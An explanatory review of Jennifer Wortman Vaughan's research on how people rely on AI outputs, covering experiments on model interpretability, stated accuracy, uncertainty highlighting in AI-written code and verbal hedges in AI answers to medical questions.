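# Jennifer Wortman Vaughan on uncertainty expression and user reliance on generative AI

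## What appropriate reliance means, and what was known before 2022

Jennifer (Jenn) Wortman Vaughan is a computer scientist at Microsoft Research in New York City who studies how people use AI systems. According to her website, she earned her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, worked at Harvard and UCLA, and joined Microsoft in 2012. She started in machine learning theory and algorithmic economics, which studies markets and incentives computationally. That early work modeled people as mathematical ideals with well-defined preferences, she recalled on a Microsoft Research (2025) podcast. Her interests shifted after a panel on AI and society, probably in 2016, at which a speaker predicted that AI would soon take all the uncertainty out of decisions. Vaughan thought this was irresponsible and complained to her colleague Hanna Wallach. Their conversations led them to research on models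 that were described as interpretable but had never been tested with real people, so they began running experiments to test them. Vaughan calls one of the first experiments her "gateway project" into research on human-computer interaction.

Much of her work since then concerns reliance, or how users decide whether to accept each output of an AI system. Appropriate reliance means accepting an output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu use the same definitions in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers.

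Suppose an AI system answers ten yes/no questions and gets six right. A user who accepts every answer scores six and overrelies four times. A more selective user accepts five of the six right answers and rejects three of the four wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong "yes" means answering "no", which is correct, so this user scores eight, two more than the AI alone, with one case of overreliance and one of underreliance.

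Under this definition, whether reliance is appropriate depends on the outcome of each decision, which can seem harsh. Passi and colleagues repeat an example from the researchers Fok and Weld, in which a person who is right 60% of the time works with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI on the one occasion when it errs, this counts as overreliance, though following the AI was plainly the sensible policy. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By contrast, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) holds that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but is merely complying with it. The disagreement matters most for very accurate systems. With a less accurate AI, such as one that is wrong four times in ten, a user has a lot to gain from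 telling its correct answers from its errors.

### How experiments measure reliance

In a typical experiment, a person sees a question and the AI's answer, then gives their own answer. Agreement is how often the person's answer matches the AI's. The experimenters randomly assign people to groups that see different versions of the system, such as one with a warning and one without, and compare agreement between the groups. Random assignment should make the groups about equally knowledgeable and equally inclined to go along with a machine, so a difference in agreement larger than chance would explain can be attributed to the version.

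Agreement alone cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because it counts accepted wrong answers the same as accepted right ones. The selective user above agreed with the AI six times out of ten, but so would a user who accepted all four wrong answers and only two of the six right ones.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
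| Accepts everything | 6 | 4 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| Selective | 5 | 1 | 6 of 10 | 8 |
| Hapless | 2 | 4 | 6 of 10 | 2 |

A warning that lowers agreement from ten to six could therefore have been very helpful or very harmful. Experimenters usually address this by counting agreement with right and wrong outputs separately. This requires them to know the correct answers, and it works badly for outputs that are partly right.

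Another difficulty, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, is that a person may agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. Random assignment keeps this from biasing comparisons between groups, but it cannot show whether a particular match was reliance. Some experimenters therefore ask people for an answer before and after they see the AI's output, and measure how much it changes. For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice, |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|, where u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

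The strength of a result as evidence also depends on when the researchers chose the analysis. A confirmatory analysis is one they fixed before collecting the data, usually by preregistering it, which means filing the hypotheses and planned tests. An exploratory analysis, chosen afterwards, is weaker evidence because anyone who tries enough comparisons will find a difference by chance.

### Visible models and missed errors

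*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the natural guess that people who can see how a model works will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The team ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The project led Vaughan into this area of research, and the final version of the paper appeared in 2021 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

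Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model, a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Each participant had a model with either two features (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and saw either the formula (the "clear" condition) or only its predictions (the "black box" condition). The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

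The formula had a known weakness because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The experimenters exploited this weakness by ending the sequence with two apartments that the model overpriced, a one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, the model alone was more accurate than the people who adjusted its figures, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model's price was far too high, people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who could not. A second experiment, with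 750 new people and prices at a tenth of the New York level, gave much the same results.

In the third experiment, the team had 1,000 people price all twelve test apartments before learning that there was a model, so that it could calculate the weight of advice. The weight of advice did not differ detectably between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. Perhaps people who had already studied an apartment were more likely to notice that it was odd. They also had their own first estimate on screen when they made the final one. Participants in the earlier experiments instead saw their guess of the model's prediction, which may have pulled their final estimate towards it.

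In the fourth experiment, the team removed that guess and showed some of the 800 participants a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning also asked them to take this into account. Among people who did not see it, those with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices than those with the black-box model. The warning moved people away from the model's mistakes, and among those who saw it the team found no significant difference between the clear and black-box groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the details of a visible formula can overload people, so that they miss an unusual case that a simple alert would bring to their attention.

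That alert is the closest thing in Vaughan's earlier work to the uncertainty signals she later studied, and it worked. But the experimenters knew beforehand where the model would fail. In practice, they suggested, somebody would have to train a second model to spot outliers. The alert also told participants to think again, and some may have lowered their estimates for that reason. The evidence on error detection comes from only one or two apartments per experiment. The three-bathroom apartments had no true price, so for those the team could measure only how far participants moved from the model's estimate, not how close they came to the right answer.

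### Stated and observed accuracy

Most users never see a model's formula. At best they see an accuracy figure, measured on examples that developers kept out of the model's training. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) examined how this figure affects people's trust in a model, and whether it still does once they have seen the model in use.

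In the first experiment, 1,994 participants each judged forty real speed dates. For each date, they read about a speed dater and the person he or she had met, predicted whether the dater would want to meet again, saw the model's yes or no, and could then change their answer. The team told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. These statements were all true, because the team had built four models with those accuracies and picked dates on which all four gave the same predictions. Halfway through, everyone saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. The team measured agreement with the model and the "switch fraction", which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the model's answer.

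Before the halfway screen, people who had heard 90% or 95% followed the model more than the rest did, although the predictions were identical. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in switching. After people had seen the 80% score, this fell to 1.4%, which was still statistically detectable. Paying some participants ten cents for every correct answer made no detectable difference.

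Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In the first, with 757 participants, people who had seen the model get everything right relied on it more when its stated accuracy was 90% rather than 60%. Stated accuracy had no detectable effect after people had seen the model score 55%. The last experiment, with 1,042 participants, gave everyone the same predictions in the second half. People who had seen a better score in the first half followed the model more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. In this experiment, stated accuracy affected reliance even after a score of 55%, which Yin and colleagues attributed to the wider gap between the two stated accuracies.

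In an exploratory analysis, they then looked at why reliance changed at the halfway point. Agreement with the model rose in all ten groups of the first experiment, even those that had expected 95% accuracy and then saw 80%, so disappointment with the model cannot explain the change. The data fitted better with people comparing the model's score with their own, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. In the second experiment, however, people who had been told 90% and then saw 55% did not clearly come to rely on the model more, even when their own score was even lower.

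Nearly everyone in the first experiment would have scored higher by accepting every prediction, though they would still have been wrong on one date in five. The study could not show whether people learned to avoid those errors, because its measures did not separate the model's right predictions from its wrong ones. An accuracy figure could not have helped people much in avoiding them, because it describes the model as a whole. It may make a person more or less willing to follow the model, but it does not show which predictions are wrong.

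### The case for showing uncertainty

A signal attached to each prediction might do better. Yin and colleagues ended by urging designers to communicate the uncertainty in every prediction, and left the best way to do it to future research. Shortly before the American presidential election of 2016, Vaughan and Wallach (2016) had already argued in *The Inescapability of Uncertainty* that AI systems should stop concealing their uncertainty and help users reason about it. They also explained how easily people misread a probability. An 80% chance of a Clinton victory meant, loosely, that she would win four out of five such elections if the forecasters' assumptions held, so a Trump victory would not by itself prove the forecast wrong. It takes many forecasts to check a forecaster's calibration, which is the match between expressed confidence and how often the output is right. A well-calibrated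 system is right about 80% of the time when it expresses 80% confidence.

By the early 2020s there was some evidence that showing a system's uncertainty helps people catch its mistakes. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a study Vaughan co-authored on AI-written code, cites earlier experiments in which showing uncertainty improved people's performance and helped them detect errors. But that evidence came mostly from systems that give one prediction at a time, such as a medical diagnosis, and can show a single confidence figure with it.

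Generative AI does not fit that arrangement. A language model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time, and the probability it gives each token in its context is called the generation probability. A long answer has hundreds of these probabilities, and none of them is the probability that the answer is true, since a false statement can consist of very likely words. Designers had to choose what kind of uncertainty to show and where to show it, with little evidence about how users would respond. When Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt in answers to medical questions for *I'm Not Sure, But…*, they still found few experiments on the subject.

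## Highlighting uncertain code, 2022 to 2025

Code completion tools suggest the next lines of a program based on what the programmer has written so far. A suggestion can look right and still contain a mistake, so highlighting the uncertain parts could save a lot of checking. OpenAI's online playground could already colour tokens by their generation probability, but Helena Vasconcelos of Stanford University and her colleagues knew of no experiment on whether such highlights help. They ran one in 2022, while Vasconcelos was an intern at Microsoft Research. Vaughan was one of her four Microsoft co-authors. The team presented early results at a workshop that year, posted a full preprint in February 2023 and published the final version in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* in April 2025.

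### Why an unlikely token may be correct

Generation probability measures how likely a model was to produce a token rather than the alternatives, and the alternatives may be just as good. Suppose a program needs a variable for a running sum, and the model gives "total" a probability of 40%, "result" 30% and "answer" 20%. Any of these names would work, but whichever one the model picks will look uncertain. The same happens when there are several correct ways to write a function. A programmer who sees a highlight on such a token may waste time looking for a mistake.

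Highlights based on generation probability can also miss errors, since a model can assign a very high probability to a token that is wrong for the task.

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought programmers would benefit more from a different number, the chance that they would have to change or delete a token to get the code they needed. A code generation model does not produce this number, so the team needed a separate predictor, which they called an edit model.

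### Two sets of highlights

The team took three easy Python exercises from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and had OpenAI's Codex write one solution to each. This Codex was a now-obsolete language model from 2022, not the later coding agent of the same name. All three solutions contained errors. Nine programmers then corrected them, with six working on each task, using unit tests, which are automatic checks that a program gives the right output.

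A token's edit probability was the fraction of those six people who changed it, deleted it or turned it into a comment. The team highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited, a total of 203 characters across the three tasks. This "edit model" was therefore a table of counts for three pieces of code and made no predictions for other code.

For the rival method, the team highlighted tokens with a generation probability below 0.694. They chose this threshold so that both methods would mark about the same amount of text, and it resulted in 205 highlighted characters. The threshold is high enough that even a token to which the model gave a two-thirds probability would be highlighted.

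The two methods marked very different parts of the code. In the Base 7 task, the program has to convert a whole number to base 7, so 100 becomes 202 (2 × 49 + 0 × 7 + 2 × 1). Codex's program put an extra 0 in every answer. The edit model marked only that "0". Generation probability marked "class", "if", "else" and "return", which were all correct. Words like these begin or end a section of code, where a model often has several reasonable ways to continue.

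Generation probability did catch some errors. In a task to find the most common word in a paragraph, it marked a misused function, which was one of the two mistakes, but also a comment and some correct code. The edit model marked both mistakes and nothing else.

### What the programmers did

Thirty programmers from a large American technology company took part, and sixteen of them had never used an AI code completion tool. Each person did all three tasks, one with no highlights, one with highlights based on generation probability and one with highlights from the edit model. The team randomised the order of the tasks and which highlighting condition went with each task. Participants had ten minutes per task and could run their code and the unit tests whenever they liked.

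| Average | No highlights | Generation probability | Edit model | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 | Edit model faster than generation probability |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% | None |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 | Fewer with edit model than with no highlights |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 | Edit model rated higher than generation probability |

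People were faster on average with the edit model's highlights than with the generation probability ones, but the gain over no highlights was only marginally significant. The true difference in speed may be larger, because 70% of people ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with the edit model's highlights.

The time limit also helps explain why so many programmers failed easy exercises. On two of the three tasks, everyone who finished early passed all the tests. Accuracy was highest with the edit model on every task, but with only thirty people this could easily be chance. Adding fewer characters suggests less work, but it is a benefit only if the code is no worse, since someone who accepts a faulty program unchanged adds no characters. Highlights based on generation probability gave no detectable benefit over unhighlighted code on any of the team's measures.

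Programmers changed the tokens highlighted by the edit model far more often than other tokens, but the model picks tokens that programmers tend to change anyway. To see whether the highlighting itself influenced them, the team ran an exploratory analysis comparing the same tokens with and without highlighting, where a token "survived" if the programmer left it unchanged.

| Tokens chosen by | Survived without highlighting | Survived when highlighted |
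|---|---|---|
| Edit model | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Generation probability | 76.8% | 73.9% |

Programmers changed nearly half of the tokens the edit model selected even when these were not highlighted, and highlighting raised this share by about 18 percentage points. For tokens selected by generation probability, highlighting made a difference of only about 3 points. Programmers evidently responded to highlights when they could see a reason to change the code, and not just because it was coloured.

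The paper also found that tokens without highlights survived more often in the edit model condition (87.1%) than tokens in plain code did (79.3%). The figure for plain code seems to be lower because it includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that, without those, about 87% of tokens survived in plain code too. The highlights seem to have drawn more edits to the marked tokens without reducing edits to the rest.

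### What programmers wanted from highlights

Even the edit model's highlights got only a neutral rating. In interviews, people complained that the highlights did not show them what to do next, such as whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the whole line. Many asked for explanations of why the tool was uncertain.

The team also showed participants mock-ups of other designs. Most disliked a single score for the whole program because they would still have to find the error themselves. Highlighting individual tokens was more useful but could fill the screen with colour, so some people suggested marking lines or blocks instead. Almost everyone rejected exact probabilities because they had neither the time nor the context to interpret them. Several did like darker and lighter shading to show what to check first.

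They also wanted control over the highlights, such as a slider for how much to highlight. Most disliked highlights that updated automatically as they typed. They did not care for a list of alternative tokens, because typing such a small fix was quicker, but they would have welcomed alternatives for a whole line or block.

### Missing code and misplaced trust

Vasconcelos and colleagues built the edit model from corrections to the same programs they tested it on, a setup they call a best case. Their results show that accurate highlights can change what programmers do, but not that anyone can produce such highlights for new code. Every program also contained errors, so the experiment did not test how people treat highlights on an entirely correct program.

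Even with better training data, an edit model would miss the kinds of bugs that programmers usually overlook, because it learns from the mistakes people correct. It also cannot highlight missing code. In Base 7, deleting the stray "0" made the program pass the unit tests, but it still lacked the code to handle a special case. Three of the nine people with edit model highlights submitted this incomplete fix, as did three of the ten with generation probability highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. Those with edit model highlights submitted it soonest, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 for generation probability and 7.53 for no highlights. The groups are too small to establish that the edit model highlights made people careless, but it is a plausible worry.

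Several participants said they took unmarked code to be correct. The team warned that highlighting might move people's misplaced trust from the code to the highlights. On its page *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, Microsoft presents the edit model as an example to follow, but also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

### Predicting errors in new code

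Vasconcelos and colleagues suggested that companies could train a general edit model on their records of how programmers change AI-written code. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) have since assembled such a dataset in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, with 53,600 edits by 1,141 developers. These records are messy. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within fifteen minutes, and deleting a whole completion does not reveal which part was wrong. About a tenth of the edits only adapted the code to the developer's preferences, for instance by renaming a variable.

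Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict the final code after seeing a developer's first edit. On fifteen problems the team wrote for this test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. A highlighting tool, however, would have to predict edits before the developer had made any.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, identified coding errors without relying on human edits. They had two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, write programs, then ran hidden tests on them. When a program failed, they used stronger models to look for the smallest patch that would make it pass, and counted the tokens the patch changed as errors. This can reveal mistakes that programmers would overlook, as long as the tests catch them. Gros and Devanbu then trained "probes", small predictors that use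 a language model's internal representation of the code to estimate the probability that each token or line is correct.

They measured success with the Brier skill score, 1 − B/B₀. B is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and B₀ is the value of B for a predictor that always gives the overall rate. If 20% of lines need changing, B₀ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a predictor with a B of 0.128 has a skill score of 0.2. A score of zero means the predictor is no better than always giving the overall rate, and a negative score means it is worse.

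For lines written by GPT-4o, generation probability scored −0.34. Rescaling the probabilities to fit known outcomes raised the score only to 0.03, while the probes reached about 0.2. But the probes did much worse on kinds of problems absent from their training data. On functions from real software projects, their best score was 0.08. A method that has GPT-4o write the program five more times and checks how often each token reappears did better there, scoring 0.19 after rescaling. Gros and Devanbu did not test any of these methods with programmers.

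Some evidence supports using generation probability. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which the tokens that models were less sure of were more often wrong. This is compatible with the poor results above, because a signal can be related to errors and still be too weak to be useful to programmers. In Gros and Devanbu's data, generation probability distinguished a faulty line from a correct one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 76% to 78% for the probes. Developers still build tools around such signals, including the interactive tool presented in *TokenScope* (2026), which shows programmers a model's uncertainty about each token.

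### Later tests with users

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, tried to make highlights based on generation probability more useful by filtering them. In early trials, highlights based on the model's uncertainty alone overwhelmed people and often fell on trivial choices such as variable names. Their programming assistant therefore uses a second language model to estimate how much each alternative token would change the program, and highlights only the choices with significant effects. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives with short explanations.

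Eighteen programmers did security-related tasks with HiLDe and with an ordinary assistant built on the same model. Their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities with HiLDe (2.67 on average, against 3.89), and they spent about 76 seconds considering each suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 with the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant had neither the highlights nor the explained alternatives, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But the explanations probably mattered a good deal, because a programmer who can fix a missing colon without help may not know that one way of scrambling passwords is safer than another.

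Even with HiLDe, no user fixed a weakness that lets an attacker reach forbidden files through a disguised link, though many picked a suggested alternative that fixed a related weakness. One person using the ordinary assistant fixed the link weakness after reading the documentation.

Highlights based on generation probability have also worked in ordinary text. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied people who used a language model to research consumer choices. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, reports that colour-coded highlights helped people spot wrong information substantially more often and make more accurate decisions. According to Microsoft Research, the highlights marked tokens with low generation probability. This signal may suit factual claims better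 than code. A product's weight has one correct value, so if the model splits its probability among several numbers, its answer may well be wrong, whereas low probability on a variable name may only mean that several names would work.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got a worse result with factual medical questions. They gave 192 people eight AI answers each, half of them wrong. One group saw the words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the AI had given a lower probability. This group agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty. The team found no sign that the effect depended on whether the AI was right, and accuracy did not improve. Another group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning. They agreed with the AI no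 more than people who saw no uncertainty, but they used links and web searches less to check the answers.

It is unclear why shading doubtful words would make people agree more, but they may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, as some of the programmers did with unmarked code. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns of this risk. It adds that uncertainty scores based on the consistency of a model's answers will be lowest for errors that the model repeats every time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which Vaughan co-authored, suggests a different approach, in which software detects and highlights inconsistencies in a model's explanations. It found that people relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained such inconsistencies.

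## Putting doubt into words, 2023 and 2024

A language model can also express doubt in the text of its answer, with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...". Some search engines built on language models already did this in 2023. Sunnie Kim of Princeton University worked with Vaughan and three other Microsoft researchers to study how people respond to such hedges. Kim did most of the work during an internship at Microsoft. They chose words over numbers partly because people tend to find words more intuitive, and even experts often misread probabilities. Users are also less likely to overlook a hedge inside the answer than a notice beside it. The team preregistered the experiment, ran it in September 2023 and presented it in June 2024 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

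### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The team compared first-person hedges with general ones, such as "It's not clear, but...", a distinction they took from marketing research. For *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, Demi Oba and Jonah Berger had 15 people rate 26 hedged versions of the sentence "This will be a great grill". Versions containing "I", "me" or "my" were somewhat more persuasive, averaging 4.86 on a seven-point scale against 4.53 for the rest. Other raters thought the speaker sounded more confident in the first-person versions. Oba and Berger's explanation is that people who attach themselves to a claim seem willing to stand behind it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Hedging Make You a Better Communicator* reports that a later version of the research, with seven studies, reached the same conclusion but found a smaller effect when the speaker was a brand.

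If the same were true of AI, "I'm not sure, but..." might be a weaker warning than "It's not clear, but...". But the first person could just as easily make the warning stronger, because "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt, while "I think this is a great grill" expresses the speaker's support for the claim. Kim and colleagues did not predict which would happen, hypothesizing only that hedges, and the kind of hedge, would make some difference.

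### Eight medical questions

Participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. The team adapted the questions from a medical dataset, looking for ones that most people could not answer from memory and that popular search engines did not answer directly. One was whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug spironolactone for treating acne. (It has not, though doctors sometimes prescribe it for acne.)

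The team randomly assigned people to four groups, one without AI. The other three saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine whose text came almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. One group saw no hedges, one saw first-person hedges on half the answers, and one saw general hedges on half. All three groups read beforehand that the system could be wrong even when it sounded convincing.

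The AI was right on four questions and wrong on four, so someone who accepted every answer would do no better than by guessing. The team chose at random which answers included a hedge. This let them compare how people treated the same answer with and without one, but it also meant that a hedge gave no clue about which answers to reject.

| | No hedge | First-person | General | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
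| Agreement with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | n/a |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | n/a |

These figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions. People without AI never saw its answers, so their 58.4% agreement with it shows how often people would have given the same answer anyway.

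First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI and their confidence in it, and raised users' accuracy, all by statistically significant amounts compared with unhedged answers. Accuracy rose by 8.9 percentage points, or about 0.7 more correct answers out of eight. General hedges had similar effects on all three measures, but none was statistically significant.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system than unhedged answers or general hedges did. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Ratings of the system's competence, honesty and human-likeness did not change detectably, though the team had thought first-person hedges might make it seem more human. This reluctance is reasonable when a system is wrong half the time, but it would be a drawback with a good system.

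People without AI were the most accurate. They were also faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for people given unhedged answers. They reported doing their own internet search on about 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people given unhedged answers, so the AI seems to have replaced searches that would have helped people more. First-person hedges brought accuracy close to the no-AI level, so they mostly undid harm the AI had caused. Much of that harm came from the study's design, because the team picked questions so that the AI would be wrong on half of them.

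### Accuracy when the AI was wrong

The results so far come from confirmatory analyses. In an exploratory analysis, the team also split the questions by whether the AI was right, to see whether hedges reduced overreliance. On these yes/no questions, low accuracy in the first column indicates overreliance.

| People's accuracy | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
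| No-hedge group | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 83.1% |

The estimates come from several separate models, so they do not average exactly to the overall accuracies, and comparisons between groups are rough.

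Unhedged AI answers raised people's accuracy by about 11 points when the answers were right and lowered it by about 32 when they were wrong. Both kinds of hedge reduced the loss from wrong answers, but also somewhat reduced the gain from right ones. Even when the AI hedged in the first person, people accepted nearly half of its wrong answers and did worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

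### Comparing the two kinds of hedge

Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedge, but this does not show that they work and general ones do not. When the team compared the two kinds of hedge, it found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. In the main results, the two kinds differed significantly only in people's willingness to use the system. Kim and colleagues describe the effects of first-person hedges as stronger, which is true of the averages, but with 92 people in one group and 94 in the other, the gap could easily be chance.

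Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group even gives the opposite result. People who saw general hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant drop. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and not significant.

Other evidence suggests that the first person does not in itself make people cautious. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment with 2,165 Americans that compared chatbot answers using "I" with answers using "the system". People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the chatbot used "I", though only in one context. If first-person hedges make people more careful, it is presumably because the "I" comes with an admission of doubt. Kim and colleagues suggest that the first person makes any message more engaging, so it could strengthen a warning but also make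 unjustified confidence more persuasive.

### Caution about one answer or about the system

A hedge could make people doubt either the answer it appears in or the whole system. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on answers without a hedge (73.6%) as on answers with one (75.7%). This similarity alone does not show which happened. Because the hedges were random, people could have rejected more of the hedged answers and been wrong to do so about as often as they were right.

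That seems to be roughly what happened with general hedges. People who saw them became more careful only where a hedge appeared. On wrong answers without a hedge, they did no better than people who never saw any hedges (32.8% against 33.0%).

The first-person group, however, was more accurate than the no-hedge group even on answers without a hedge, by about ten points both overall (73.6% against 63.9%) and on the wrong answers alone (43.6% against 33.0%). The team did not test these differences, but they suggest that seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people warier of the rest.

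People in this group also responded to individual hedges. Their confidence in the AI's answer was 3.44 when it had a hedge and 3.88 when it did not. They said they had based their own answer on the AI's answer 57.4% of the time with a hedge and 73.2% without. They reported more internet searches with a hedge (34.1% against 23.0%).

The wider caution may stem from how participants interpreted the hedges. The team asked the 186 people in the two hedge groups when and why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it did so when it could not answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources or could not understand what it found. Ten thought the question was hard, and five took the hedge as encouragement to check the answer. A few suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability or trying to seem thoughtful.

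About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the limitations of the AI itself, compared with 7% of those who saw general hedges. People who saw general hedges more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information, or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). Someone who thinks the system is weak has a reason to doubt all its answers, rather than just its answer to one hard question. This could explain why first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, but it is only a plausible guess, because the difference in blaming the AI amounts to about 19 people against 7.

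It is less clear what the more cautious people did differently. Overall, the first-person group took no longer than the no-hedge group, and the team found no significant difference in how often the two groups searched or used the links. The more cautious people may have read the answers more closely, which would have been enough to expose two of the four wrong ones. The AI answered "No" when asked whether Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, but then described Benadryl's ingredient as an antihistamine and Rhinocort's as a steroid. It also called deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, a serious side effect of the drug Ocella when the question was whether it is a common one.

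### When a random hedge does more good than harm

Hedges cost accuracy when the AI is right, so whether they help overall depends on how often it is right. Suppose a hedge raises accuracy by g points on wrong answers and lowers it by l points on right ones, and a share p of the hedged answers are right. The average effect of a hedge is then

(1 − p) × g − p × l,

which is positive only when p is less than g / (g + l).

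First-person hedges raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, a gain of 8.4 points, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right, a loss of 3.0 points. They therefore improve accuracy on average only if fewer than about 74% (8.4 / 11.4) of the hedged answers are correct. For general hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, so the break-even point is about 57% (15.2 / 26.9). If hedges are unrelated to correctness, as they were in the experiment, hedged answers are correct as often as the AI's answers overall. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge would lower people's accuracy by about 2 points on average, and a random general hedge by about 9.

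This calculation is illustrative and relies on exploratory estimates, so small errors in them can change the break-even point substantially. If the true loss from a first-person hedge were 6 points instead of 3, the break-even point would fall from 74% to 58%. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to hedges from a more accurate system, and it leaves out any effect on answers without a hedge.

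Hedges would work much better if they fell mainly on wrong answers. An AI that was right 90% of the time overall, but only half the time when it hedged, would be below both break-even points. This experiment placed hedges at random, so it did not test whether language models can hedge that selectively.

### Limits of the experiment

Each hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so the hedged and unhedged answers differed in more than the doubt they expressed. In the Ocella example, the question was whether blood clots were a common side effect. The unhedged answer began with "Yes", while the hedged versions said only that clots seemed to be a serious side effect, which did not directly answer the question. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore have come from the missing "Yes" or "No". An extra group that saw answers with neither a hedge nor an opening "Yes" or "No" could have shown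 how much.

The first-person and general hedges also differed in wording as well as perspective, which complicates the comparison between them. General hedges always continued with "it seems like", while first-person hedges used "I would guess" or "I'd guess" on three of the four right answers and on none of the wrong ones. If a guess sounds weaker, people in the first-person group should have rejected more right answers. The estimated loss on right answers was smaller in that group, so the wording does not explain away the results.

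The participants were American crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, younger and better educated than the US population. The team first recruited workers with a "Masters" qualification, which Amazon grants for good past performance, but found only 101 in a week and dropped the requirement. It excluded 252 of the 656 complete responses, including 5 of the 101 collected under the Masters requirement and 247 of the 555 that came later. The most common reason was that workers failed a check on which questions they had just answered. Other responses were off-topic, including one that began "I cannot directly access or analyze the responses of other AI systems".

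The team set the exclusion rules in advance, but dropping 38% of responses left an unusually attentive sample. About nine in ten of the remaining participants in the hedge groups said they had noticed the hedges, and less attentive users might miss more of them. Exclusions after random assignment can also make groups less comparable if the version people saw affected who failed the checks. To limit this risk, the team judged whether written answers were off-topic without considering which group each person was in.

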